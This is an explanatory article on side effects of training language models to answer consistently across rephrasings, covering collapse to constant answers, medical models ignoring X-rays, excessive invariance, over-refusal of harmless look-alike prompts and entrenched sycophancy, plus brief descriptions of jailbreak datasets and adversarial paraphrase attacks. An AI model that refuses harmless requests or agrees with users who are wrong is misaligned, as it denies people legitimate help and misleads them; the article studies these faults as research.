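# Side effects of training models to be invariant across rephrasings

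## Invariance across rephrasings and how models are trained for it

A language model is invariant across rephrasings when it gives the same answer to the same request in any wording. Developers train models for this property, but the training sometimes produces something that only resembles it. The questions "Can my dog eat cooked chicken?", "Is cooked chicken OK for dogs?" and "There's cooked chicken left over from dinner, can I give it to the dog?" should all get the answer yes, because plain cooked chicken is fine for most dogs. "Can my dog eat cooked chicken bones?" adds only one word to the first question, but the right answer is no, because cooked bones splinter.

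The question about bones shares more words with the original than either harmless rewording does, so overlap in wording is a poor guide to whether the answer should change. Whether the right answer has changed and whether the model's answer has changed are separate matters, which gives four cases:

| | The model's answer stays the same | The model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The right answer is the same** ("Is cooked chicken OK for dogs?") | Invariance, as intended | Unwanted sensitivity |
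| **The right answer is different** ("Can my dog eat cooked chicken bones?") | Excessive invariance | Wanted sensitivity |

Sensitivity, meaning that the output changes when the input does, is a fault in the top row but necessary in the bottom one. Testing a model only with rewordings covers only the top row, where a model that answered yes to every question about dogs and food would get a perfect score.

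Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tested both rows in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations, and reworded the ethically loaded phrases at five strengths, the strongest aiming to replace every word. As a control, they reversed the meaning of a phrase, for example by changing a patient's preference from treatment A to treatment B. The models departed from their usual choice in fewer than 9% of trials under rewording, which was not statistically different from the 3% rate when nothing had changed. The rate rose sharply under reversal, so the models were clearly not giving consistent answers by ignoring the text. However, this was a fairly easy test of the top row, since only one phrase in a long case description changed at a time.

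### The definition and the assumption behind it

Let f(x) be the model's output on a prompt x, and let t be a rewrite from some set T. The model is invariant to T if

f(x) = f(t(x)) for every prompt x and every t in T.

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for training models to be consistent. Alongside invariance, they describe a second property, equivariance, written as f(t(x)) = t′(f(x)), which means that a change t in the prompt should produce a matching change t′ in the answer. The bottom row of the table requires equivariance.

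Someone still has to decide what counts as the same output. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) asked eight small open models to sort news items into four categories and reply in JSON, a standard data format. They wrote the instructions in four equivalent wordings. The chosen category mostly stayed the same across wordings, but for some models the format did not. Llama 3 8B Instruct was nearly invariant in the categories it chose, but the share of its replies with usable JSON fell from 95% with the base wording to 15% with one paraphrase.

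Researchers must also choose the set T. It may contain ordinary paraphrases, but safety work more often pairs a clean prompt, which is the original request, with a wrapped prompt, which adds cues or framing that the model should ignore. The wrapping might be a user's remark that they favour answer B, or a film script built around a request for bomb-making instructions.

Every training method described below assumes that the rewrites leave the right answer unchanged. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, wrote this assumption as f\*(x) = f\*(x̂), where f\* is a perfect classifier and x̂ is the rewritten example. The training objective does not check whether the rewrites meet this condition. If a paraphrasing program shortened "cooked chicken bones" to "cooked chicken", the training would push the model towards the same answer for both.

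The theoretical part of the same paper helps show how far such an error could spread. Each example is a point, and two points are connected if a rewrite can turn one into the other. If rewrites never change the right answer, the points form separate groups that each have a single label, so one labelled example is enough to label its whole group. More varied rewriting joins small groups together, so the developer needs fewer labels. But a single rewrite that changes the meaning would connect a "yes" group to a "no" group, and labels would then spread between them. More varied rewriting also gives more chances for this to happen.

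Xie and colleagues mainly rephrased text by back-translation, which translates a sentence into another language and back again. This gives little control over which words survive, so for texts whose topic depends on keywords they offered another method that replaced only the uninformative words. Researchers now tend to use language models to check paraphrases. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had one model judge whether each paraphrase asked for the same information as the original, and a second test whether the two implied each other. Human annotators who reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs agreed with the result in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. With wrapped prompts, the developer has to judge what is relevant, deciding for instance that a user's opinion has no bearing on the answer.

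### Four ways of training for it

The oldest approach is data augmentation. The developer takes an example x with a known right answer y, rewrites x, and trains the model on the rewrites with the same y:

minimise E[ −log p(y | t(x)) ]

Here E is the average over examples and rewrites, and p(y | t(x)) is the probability the model assigns to the right answer given the rewrite. No term compares two outputs. The model becomes invariant by learning to answer every version correctly, so someone must supply the right answers.

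A consistency loss does away with that requirement and compares the outputs directly:

minimise E[ d( f(x), f(t(x)) ) ]

The function d measures how far apart two outputs are. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) used a general form of this expression to cover seven methods, and in their version f may be the model's internal state as well as its text. In language-model safety, the target is usually the model's own behaviour on the clean prompt. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) fine-tunes the model to respond to the wrapped prompt as it did to the clean one, and activation consistency training (ACT) does the same for the model's internal activations. The expression doesn't include a right answer, so a model can bring it to zero by giving the same output to every prompt. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend keeping an ordinary accuracy term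 beside it "to prevent trivial solutions". Xie and colleagues had already added the consistency loss to a normal loss on labelled examples, weighting the two equally in most of their experiments.

Adversarial training replaces the average rewrite with the worst one available:

minimise E[ max over t in T of loss( f(t(x)), y ) ]

In this procedure, the developer alternates between searching for the rewrite on which the model does worst and training the model on that rewrite. A trained model can do the search. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a paraphrase generator trained to find rewordings that make a question-answering model answer incorrectly. It was built as a test, but a generator of this kind could supply the search. A failure counts only if a judge finds the rewording equivalent to the original question. Without this check, the generator could easily make answers wrong by changing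 the question. Some versions of the procedure search over small disturbances to the model's internal activations instead of over wordings.

Refusal fine-tuning looks different from the other three. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe it as fine-tuning on harmful queries paired with refusals. In symbols, with H for a collection of harmful prompts and r for a refusal:

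minimise E over x in H of [ −log p(r | x) ]

Refusal training encourages invariance only indirectly. The loss scores each prompt separately, and the prompts are not rewrites of a single request. One may ask for a phishing email and the next for a weapon, as long as the model should decline both. The model learns to treat thousands of differently worded prompts alike because they all lead to the same kind of response, but the objective does not specify which shared feature the model should rely on. It also does not specify where refusals should stop, unless the developer adds harmless prompts with helpful answers.

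Some datasets bring refusal fine-tuning close to an explicit consistency objective. One is WildJailbreak, which *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced. Its builders disguised plain harmful requests with two to seven tactics taken from real jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). They then reused the refusals written for the plain requests as the targets for the disguised ones. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports 82,728 items in this part of the dataset.

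### Why developers train for it

Models change their answers when only the wording changes, and more often than their benchmark scores suggest. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested more than twenty models on questions with at least five checked wordings each, and counted the questions that a model got right in some wordings and wrong in others. For the median model, these made up 55% of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 37% of the exam questions in MMLU, and 20 to 24% of two mathematics sets and a test of tool use. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the figure was only 6%, but the models got most of those questions wrong in every wording.

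Some of this variation could be chance, since a model that samples its words at random may answer differently on a second try. In the same paper, two samples from Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was identical and 17.2% of the time when it differed. Average scores hide most of these changes because gains and losses cancel. In the group's earlier study, Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original questions and by majority vote over the paraphrases, but its result (right, wrong or not attempted) differed between the two on 23% of the questions.

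Larger models change their answers less when a question is reworded. GPT-4.1's result changed on about 3% of grade-school mathematics problems in that earlier study, and the frontier models in the medical experiment hardly reacted to rewording. Everyday paraphrase is therefore a weaker reason for this training than it was, at least for the best models, but worst cases remain a reason for it. Stronger models generally made fewer errors on any single paraphrase from *Hallucination-R1*, but they still failed on some questions when the generator could try several. Jailbreaks are designed to be worst cases, but a user can also press a wrong opinion on a model without trying to make it fail.

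The technique was first used to reduce the number of labelled examples needed for training. Before 2019, researchers had trained models to give stable predictions when random noise disturbed their inputs or internal states. Xie and colleagues replaced the noise with realistic changes, using back-translation for text and image edits for pictures. With 20 labelled film reviews, their model reached an error rate of 4.2%, lower than the previous best model had achieved with 25,000. By 2024 the focus had shifted to robustness. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on reworded instructions, then trained them further with rewards that the models computed for themselves. Chua and colleagues devised BCT to reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025),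 in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, added ACT and applied both methods to jailbreaks, on models up to Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the matching to other internal parts of the network and to more kinds of attack. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed the source of the training text. The model answers the wrapped prompt itself, and a frozen copy that sees only the clean prompt scores the answer word by word. This reduced the rate at which models adopted a user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for the ordinary version of the training.

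The target that models are trained to match has changed since 2019, and this matters for the side effects. In 2019, labelled examples taught the model the right answers, and the consistency loss extended those answers to other inputs. BCT and ACT instead use the model's own behaviour on the clean prompt as the target. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this training makes existing good behaviour more robust but does not teach new good behaviour. If the behaviour on the clean prompt is bad, the method has no way to detect it.

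### Over-refusal and how researchers measure it

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is the best-documented side effect of safety training. It often affects look-alike prompts, which are harmless requests whose wording or style resembles that of harmful ones. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), refusal training led two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of look-alike prompts. A model that refused everything would be perfectly harmless but completely useless, as Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *XSTest*, so a test of refusals needs both harmful and look-alike prompts.

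Three collections of prompts come up repeatedly in the experiments on this problem:

- XSTest has 250 safe prompts of ten types, such as "kill a Python process" (stopping a computer program), and 200 unsafe ones made from them by minimal edits, such as "kill a person". Those pairs test the bottom row of the table directly. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, though by 2024 newer models answered nearly all of them.
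- OR-Bench, from Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, has 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories, which a language model produced by rewriting harmful ones and a panel of three others then screened. A hard subset holds about 1,000 of them, and 600 toxic prompts catch models that simply comply with everything.
- The benign part of WildJailbreak includes plain harmless requests and 78,706 harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, so it tests for over-refusal set off by an elaborate style as well as by alarming words.

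Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. These finished models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the correlation cannot show how much any one method contributes. Newer models generally refused fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors, so the trade-off is not fixed.

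### The possible side effects

- A model may give constant answers, or stop using the evidence in a prompt, because a fixed output satisfies a consistency loss perfectly.
- It may show excessive invariance, keeping its answer after a small edit that ought to change it.
- It may refuse more harmless requests after consistency training, if it learns to refuse whatever resembles a wrapped harmful prompt.
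- Refusal fine-tuning may create refusal triggers, harmless words or phrases that the model has come to associate with refusing.
- A model may learn the particular rewordings in its training data and remain sensitive to new ones, a weakness that Han and colleagues report in consistency training on fixed, pre-generated responses.
- A model trained to disregard users' opinions may also disregard users who are right.
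- Existing misbehaviour may become more consistent, as Africa and Mani found for sycophancy in models that they had deliberately made sycophantic.

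## Constant answers and ignored evidence

A model can bring a consistency loss to zero without reading the question. Suppose it gives the same output c to every prompt. Then f(x) and f(t(x)) are both c, and

E[ d( f(x), f(t(x)) ) ] = E[ d(c, c) ] = 0

because any output is at distance zero from itself. The choice of rewrites makes no difference, and neither does the choice of distance. A constant internal state gives zero in the same way, if both of the states compared come from the model in training.

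A consistency loss can favor a model that always gives the same answer over one that is always right. In a simple example, two models are asked whether a dog can eat cooked chicken, plain rice, cooked chicken bones and grapes, with each question worded two ways. The right answer is yes for the first two foods and no for the last two. A model that says yes to all eight prompts has a consistency loss of zero and an accuracy of 50%. The second model answers every prompt correctly, but gives the right answer a probability of 90% in the original wording and 80% in the rewording. Its loss is about 0.04 on a common measure, the symmetric Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two sets of probabilities match exactly.

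### What an accuracy term changes

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used a combined loss that rules this solution out:

L = ½ [ KL(p‖p′) + KL(p′‖p) ] + λ [ −log p(y) − log p′(y) ]

Here p and p′ are the model's yes/no probabilities for a question and its paraphrase, y is the right answer, and λ sets the weight of the accuracy term. With λ = 1, the averages over the four dog questions are:

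| Model | Consistency term | Accuracy term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes with 99% probability to everything | 0 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| Gives yes and no 50% each on everything | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Right every time, with 90% and then 80% probability | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Right every time, with certainty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No constant model can score below 1.39, so constant answers are no longer a best solution. This protection depends on the weight λ and on the mix of answers. If λ is below about 0.04, the model that always splits its probability evenly scores better than the one that is right but uneven. If 81% of the right answers were yes, a constant model could bring its accuracy term down to 0.97. The accuracy term also means that training needs right answers again.

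### Where the target comes from

BCT avoids the problem in most cases without needing correct answers. Its loss is −log p( y₀(x) | t(x) ), where y₀(x), the original model's response to the clean prompt, stays fixed during training. If the original model answered the dog questions yes, yes, no and no, the loss penalizes a model that always says yes for missing two of the four targets. This works only if the targets differ across questions.

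If every prompt in the training set is harmful and the original model refused them all, every target is a refusal. With r for the refusal, the loss becomes −log p( r | t(x) ) for every x, and a model that refuses everything brings it to zero. The refusals may vary in wording, with one mentioning weapons and another phishing, but the loss still doesn't reward answering any prompt. Irpan and colleagues used a refusal-only set like this with Gemini. A model trained this way won't necessarily end up refusing everything, since it starts out answering harmless questions and developers usually stop training early. But the loss does nothing to preserve that behavior unless the training set also includes harmless prompts with helpful targets. ACT is less exposed to this problem, provided its targets come from a frozen copy of the model, because the activations for two harmful prompts differ even when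 both lead to a refusal.

The problem is worst when the targets change during training. In *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2022) trained T0, a general text model with 3 billion parameters, on pairs of prompts for the same task. The model's prediction for each prompt was the target for the other, so the targets changed as the model did, and a drift towards one label in one step could become part of the target in the next. When the researchers updated all the model's weights, the model ended up making nearly the same prediction for every example on almost all of the 11 datasets. On Story Cloze, where the model picks one of two endings for a story, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 51.5%.

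Zhou and colleagues took two precautions. They froze the original weights and trained a small number of added ones, a method called LoRA, and they stopped training before the collapse. To see it coming without labels, they used Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of prompt pairs that agree, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the model uses each label. Suppose a model says yes to seven of the eight dog prompts and no to one. Three of the four pairs agree, so P is 0.75. But a model that says yes this often would agree with itself 78% of the time by chance, so κ is −0.14. A model that answers all eight correctly has a κ of 1.

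With both precautions, accuracy rose on 9 of the 11 datasets, by up to 10.6 percentage points. On one of the other two, it fell from 69.2% to 58.3% because kappa led to a bad stopping point.

A more stable target also helps. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) used the majority answer across 4 to 15 wordings as the target and skipped any example without a strict majority. On the same 11 datasets, agreement rose by 11.6% on average and the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 8.9%, again without labels. When they reran the method of Zhou and colleagues, agreement fell slightly. Majority voting works because the answer a model repeats across wordings is more often the right one. It would not help a model that already said yes to nearly everything, since the majority answers would nearly all be yes too.

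### Collapse in a medical model

Sadanandan and Behzadan ran into constant answers while training MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google that takes images and text. They asked it yes/no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether there was fluid around the lungs, and measured its flip rate, or how often the answer changes when the question is paraphrased. They trained LoRA weights in five of the model's 34 layers.

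With the consistency loss alone, the model answered "Yes" to every question within one pass through the training data, whatever the X-ray showed. Accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%, as expected from the dog example, because the correct answer was yes for 79 of the test questions and no for the other 79.

The researchers then trained with the combined loss on 500 paraphrase pairs. The flip rate fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, or from 23 questions to 7. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions that could easily be chance. The trained model answered yes to 76 questions and no to 82, so it had not collapsed to a constant answer. On 250 questions from PadChest, a Spanish X-ray collection the model had not trained on, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

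It is unclear how much of this came from the consistency term. The accuracy term trains the model to give the right answer to both wordings, which is ordinary data augmentation, and the paper reports no run with that term alone. A model card hosted by AlphaNeural, for a small research model from Sadanandan's later work, suggests that augmentation alone can greatly reduce the flip rate. The rate was 4.8% after training with every paraphrase and 67.1% after training with one fixed phrasing, though the 4.8% is for wordings that the model had seen in training.

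Both terms of the combined loss would be wrong for a pair such as "Is there a pneumothorax?" (a collapsed lung) and "Can you rule out pneumothorax?", because the two questions have opposite answers. The training paraphrases came from the researchers' own PSF-Med benchmark, which filters out pairs where only one question contains a phrase such as "rule out", "exclude" or "absent".

A filter based on a list of phrases can miss cases, though. In PSF-Med, rewordings labelled as negation patterns changed answers 39.4% of the time, compared with 7 to 10% for the other types. This may be because models are sensitive to such wording, but the filter may also have missed some pairs with opposite answers. The researchers' group, SAIL Lab at the University of New Haven, has since had a language model check every pair and clinicians audit 1,200 of them.

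"Rule out" questions appear in a separate part of the MedGemma paper, which examined the model before consistency training. On one X-ray with a pneumothorax, an internal feature (a direction in the model's activations) averaged 344.5 for questions about whether a finding was present and exactly zero for questions about ruling one out, so the model's activations differed between the two kinds of question before that training. Sadanandan and Behzadan did not test whether the model still answered them differently afterward.

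### Answers that do not depend on the image

A model can also ignore part of its input without giving constant answers. It might answer yes whenever a question mentions an enlarged heart and no whenever it mentions a collapsed lung, because those answers are usually right in its training data. Such a model gives stable answers to paraphrases without using the X-ray. Fleiss' kappa would not detect this, because the model's answers vary from question to question. An accuracy term discourages it only to the extent that the answer can't be predicted from the question alone.

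Two tests can detect the problem by checking whether the answer changes. An input-removal test takes away the evidence, here the X-ray, and an input-swap test replaces it with evidence from another case.

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) applied both tests to three published medical models, none of which had been trained for consistency under paraphrase. The full benchmark pairs 19,748 questions with about 92,000 paraphrases. The tests used 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present, with X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital.

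| Model | Flip rate | Same answer with a blank image | Answer changes with another patient's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

Of the three models, MedGemma-27B was the most consistent, and its answers depended least on the image. CheXagent doesn't fit a simple trade-off between consistency and dependence on the image, because it changed its answers across rephrasings most often but ranked second in how often it kept the same answer when the image was blank. MedGemma-27B was also the most accurate, at 74.8% on questions with verified answers, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed how little its answers depended on the image.

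It is easy to read too much into these percentages, because an unchanged answer on a single question does not prove that the model ignored the image. A model that used every X-ray would still have to answer when given a blank one, and if it answered no, that would match its answer for every patient without the finding. Another patient's X-ray may also call for the same answer as the first.

*Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested whether consistency training makes the problem worse. It compared five configurations of two medical models on 98 questions from MIMIC-CXR, balanced between yes and no answers, and 861 from PadChest, where 81% of the correct answers were yes. For LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model, only 78 and 732 questions were usable, respectively. Two configurations were the published models, without consistency training. The other three were trained with LoRA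 to give the same probabilities for a question and its paraphrases. The paper mentions no accuracy term in that training.

The researchers called an answer "Dangerous" if it stayed the same across all five paraphrases and also stayed the same without the image. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset, a lower flip rate went with a higher share of Dangerous answers, with a correlation of −0.89. Part of this follows from the definition, because an answer that flips cannot count as Dangerous. It is fairer to count every answer that stayed the same without the image, whether or not it flipped under paraphrase:

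| Configuration | Trained for consistency | Flip rate, MIMIC-CXR / PadChest | Same answer without the image, MIMIC-CXR / PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, as published | No | 42.9% / 81.7% | 55.1% / 42.9% |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers trained | Yes | 20.4% / 43.6% | 65.3% / 71.8% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers trained | Yes | 4.1% / 23.8% | 80.6% / 78.5% |
| LLaVA-Rad, as published | No | 30.8% / 1.5% | 79.5% / 99.3% |
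| LLaVA-Rad, trained | Yes | 21.8% / 25.4% | 67.9% / 64.9% |

The correlation with the flip rate is still −0.83 on this count, so the definition explains only a little of the correlation. For MedGemma, more consistency training went with fewer flips and less dependence on the image on both datasets. The evidence is clearer on MIMIC-CXR. With balanced answers, a model that was always right with the image and always said yes without it would keep the same answer 50% of the time. The published MedGemma was close to that at 55.1%, and the version with all layers trained was far above it.

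After consistency training, by contrast, LLaVA-Rad's answers depended more on the image on both datasets, and its flip rate on MIMIC-CXR also fell. So consistency training does not always teach a model to ignore evidence, but two models are too few to show which outcome is more common.

The published LLaVA-Rad also shows that a model can give nearly constant answers without any consistency training. It had the lowest flip rate in *Consistent but Dangerous*, 1.5% on PadChest, and 99.3% of its answers there stayed the same when the image was removed. On SAIL Lab's leaderboard, it answered yes to more than 98% of the original PadChest questions, and the lab leaves such results out of its averages. Flip rates evidently depend heavily on how they are measured, since LLaVA-Rad's rate on PadChest was 58.2% in *PSF-Med*. That study used a larger set of questions and read the answers from the model's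 generated text, while *Consistent but Dangerous* compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly.

Swapping images gave stronger evidence than removing them. The researchers replaced each X-ray with five others chosen at random. Depending on the configuration, 78 to 97% of the Dangerous answers stayed the same after the swap, compared with 26 to 77% of the answers that were consistent but changed without the image. The model card hosted by AlphaNeural also supports using swaps. On its small research model, confidence was no better than chance at identifying answers that did not depend on the image, while rerunning the model with another patient's X-ray scored 0.83 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

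*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found a similar pattern in pathology, where models answer questions about microscope slides. SlideChat, the most stable of four systems under rewording, lost no accuracy when the slide was missing or belonged to another case. Yet it changed a quarter of its answers when only the sentence framing the question varied. A model that ignores the image depends on the text, which can make it sensitive to wording.

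A model can become more consistent without relying less on the image. *PSF-Med* set the internal feature described above to zero whenever MedGemma-4B ran, without retraining the model. The flip rate fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, and the share of answers that stayed the same with a blank image fell from 66.4% to 63.1%. Accuracy dropped by 1.3 points. It is less clear what the feature represents. The MedGemma training paper links it to the difference between presence and exclusion, while *PSF-Med* links it to the difference between formal and casual phrasing. The question "Does this show X?" activates the feature strongly in one paper and hardly at all in the other. If the feature represents presence versus exclusion, setting it to zero could make it harder for the model to tell "is there" from "can you rule out".

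*Consistent but Dangerous* suggests a training loss that would reward consistency only when the answer differs from the one given without the image. The researchers have not tested this loss, and it would give no credit for consistency on the many questions where the answer without the image is correct by luck. Balancing the training data is simpler. The small model on AlphaNeural learned from data with equal numbers of yes and no answers for each finding, so it could not exceed 50% accuracy using the text alone.

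### How far this applies to general language models

The algebra at the start of this section applies to a model of any size, but whether training reaches a constant answer depends on the setup. T0's collapse shows that it can happen in a general text model with no images. But both T0 and MedGemma chose from a short list of labels, and moving all the probability onto "yes" is a small change for a model that only says yes or no. A general assistant writes long responses that differ from prompt to prompt, and BCT uses those responses as fixed targets, so answering every prompt alike would give the model a high training loss. The exception is a training set in which every target is a refusal, because a refusal can fit any prompt.

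Ignored evidence is harder to rule out in a general model. The evidence might be a document, a search result or a patient's history, and a capable model can often guess the answer without it, from the question and what it already knows. In *PSF-Med*, greater size did not help, as the larger MedGemma depended less on the image than the smaller one. However, the frontier models in the reversal test by Chandak and colleagues did use the case description.

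Current frontier models still change their answers when X-ray questions are reworded. In August 2026, SAIL Lab found that on the 500 hardest questions from each of three datasets, the share of paraphrase pairs with different answers ranged from 5.7% for Kimi K3 to 11.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The leaderboard has no results without the image, so a lower rate could mean either that a model reads the X-rays better or that it uses them less. For text, an equivalent test would run a model before and after consistency training, with the document removed or swapped for one that contradicts what the model already knows. Without that contradiction, a model that never read the swapped document could still give the right answer.

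## Excessive invariance: missing changes that matter

A model can use all of its evidence and give varied answers but still show excessive invariance, which means missing changes that matter. For example, it might answer yes to a question about cooked chicken and still answer yes when the question is changed to cooked chicken bones. Researchers first studied this error in image classifiers and found that training a model to withstand harmless changes could make it miss more of the changes that matter.

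### The two errors

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defined the two opposite errors. Let f be the classifier and O an "oracle" that gives every input its true label (in experiments, people do this). Let x be an input that f classifies correctly, and x\* an altered input at most ε away from x.

- Unwanted sensitivity: f(x\*) ≠ f(x), although O(x\*) = O(x).
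- Excessive invariance: f(x\*) = f(x), although O(x\*) ≠ O(x).

An image that people can't recognize as belonging to any class does not count as the second error. Without the limit ε, the second error would be trivial to find, because any 3 that the model misreads as an 8 would count as an altered version of every 8 in the dataset.

Standard adversarial training for images trains the model to give the same answer for every image within a distance ε of a training image. Like the other methods, it assumes that the true label stays the same under these changes. Where the label does change, the training teaches the model the wrong answer.

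### Distance-oracle misalignment

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs with the same label as x are closer to x than any input with a different label, a condition most simple distances don't meet.

Suppose the distance between two questions is the number of words that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. "Can my dog eat cooked chicken bones?" is at distance 1 from the original question, and its answer is no. "Is cooked chicken OK for dogs?" is at distance 6, and its answer is still yes. A developer who wants to train the model to keep its answer within some radius ε then has this problem:

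1. The nearest question with a different answer is at distance 1.
2. With a radius below 1, the training covers neither question, so the model may still change its answer on the harmless rewording.
3. With a radius of 6, the training covers the rewording but also the question about bones, and a model that meets the objective has to answer yes to both.

Any radius from 1 to 5 is even worse, because it covers the bones but not the rewording. The same happens with pictures. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. They then added random noise to the original photograph, exactly equal in size to the change made by the pineapple, and the noise was imperceptible.

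A better distance would solve the problem, but the paper proves that a perfectly aligned one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, a classifier can store one labeled example of each class and give every new input the label of the nearest example. It makes no mistakes, because the nearest example is always the one from the input's own class. Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs with the same label and 1 between two with different labels.

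But the lemma's standard is stricter than a developer needs for choosing safe rewrites. An aligned distance would have to place every question whose answer is yes closer to every other yes question than to any no question, whatever the topic. The developer only needs to know whether two prompts ask the same thing. Someone who doesn't know whether chicken bones are dangerous can still see that the word changes the question.

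### Similarity of meaning in text

Researchers often measure the distance between texts with embeddings, which represent a word or passage as a list of numbers. A common measure is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Sadanandan and Behzadan took a similarity above 0.95 as confirmation that two X-ray questions were paraphrases when they collected cases for their analysis of MedGemma. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026), which rewrites questions to find ambiguous ones, cites average similarities of 0.883 to 0.999 as evidence that its rewrites keep the label.

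A high similarity score is weak evidence that two sentences mean the same thing, because adding "not" or "bones" leaves the rest of a sentence unchanged. Similarity also poorly predicts how a model will react. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan found a correlation of only −0.09 between a question's similarity to its paraphrase and whether the answer flipped.

Distances between a model's internal states have a similar weakness. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) found that rewrites that kept the meaning shifted these states strongly, sometimes more than edits that changed the meaning. Those edits also changed the wording, so the experiment can't separate the effects of wording and content.

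Faghih and colleagues point out that earlier studies often used paraphrases that had not been rigorously checked, so it is unclear whether the model was inconsistent or the paraphrase had changed the meaning.

### The evidence from images

Models can become excessively invariant without being trained for invariance. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) found this in ordinary image classifiers. The researchers built a network that can also run backwards. Its last layer holds 1,000 numbers that determine the class and many more that the classifier ignores. The researchers combined the 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another, and ran the network backwards to produce an image. The image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first. A similar attack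 worked on ResNet-152, a standard network.

Jacobsen and colleagues blamed the usual training loss, which rewards a model for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest. They proposed an alternative loss that adds a penalty whenever the ignored numbers still help to predict the label.

Training for robustness can add to the problem. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the simple example of a classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white. This step removes most small changes in brightness, so the classifier is very robust to them. But it also makes some images that people read as a 1 identical to images they read as a 4.

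Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, a program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the original's pixels towards it. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, no pixel could change by more than 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labeled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. The success rate was 37% for the automatic changes and 88% for the handmade ones.

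The researchers gave these images to a model with a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87% of the test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move it away from the correct label. The proof is valid, and the model kept the original label on 96% of the automatically altered images. But it agreed with the people on only about 60% of those images (the paper gives both 60% and 63%) and on 12% of the handmade ones.

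Other models show the two errors moving in opposite directions. The figures here are for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel:

| Model | Keeps the original label under a standard attack | Agrees with people when the digit has changed |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0% | 33% |
| Binary-ABS, a robust classifier | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 92% | 0% |

The last column is based on few images, because only 21 of the 100 automatic changes of this size altered the digit for at least 70% of the people. But the researchers also trained a series of models with higher and higher limits on the size of the changes, and the models agreed with people less as the limit rose. Even a model trained with a fairly cautious limit of 0.2 did worse on the altered digits than a model with no defense.

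These models still classify 99% of ordinary digits correctly, and Tramèr and colleagues use a small mathematical example to explain why. The true class z is −1 or +1, and a feature x₁ = z/2 determines the label. A second feature, x₂, is also −1 or +1. It has little to do with the class in general, but it nearly always matches z in the cleaned training data. A change slightly larger than 0.5 can flip the sign of x₁, and therefore the true label, while flipping x₂ takes a change of at least 1. Training against changes of up to 0.99 therefore favors a model that uses only x₂. That model scores almost perfectly on the dataset, even under attack, but misses every change to x₁.

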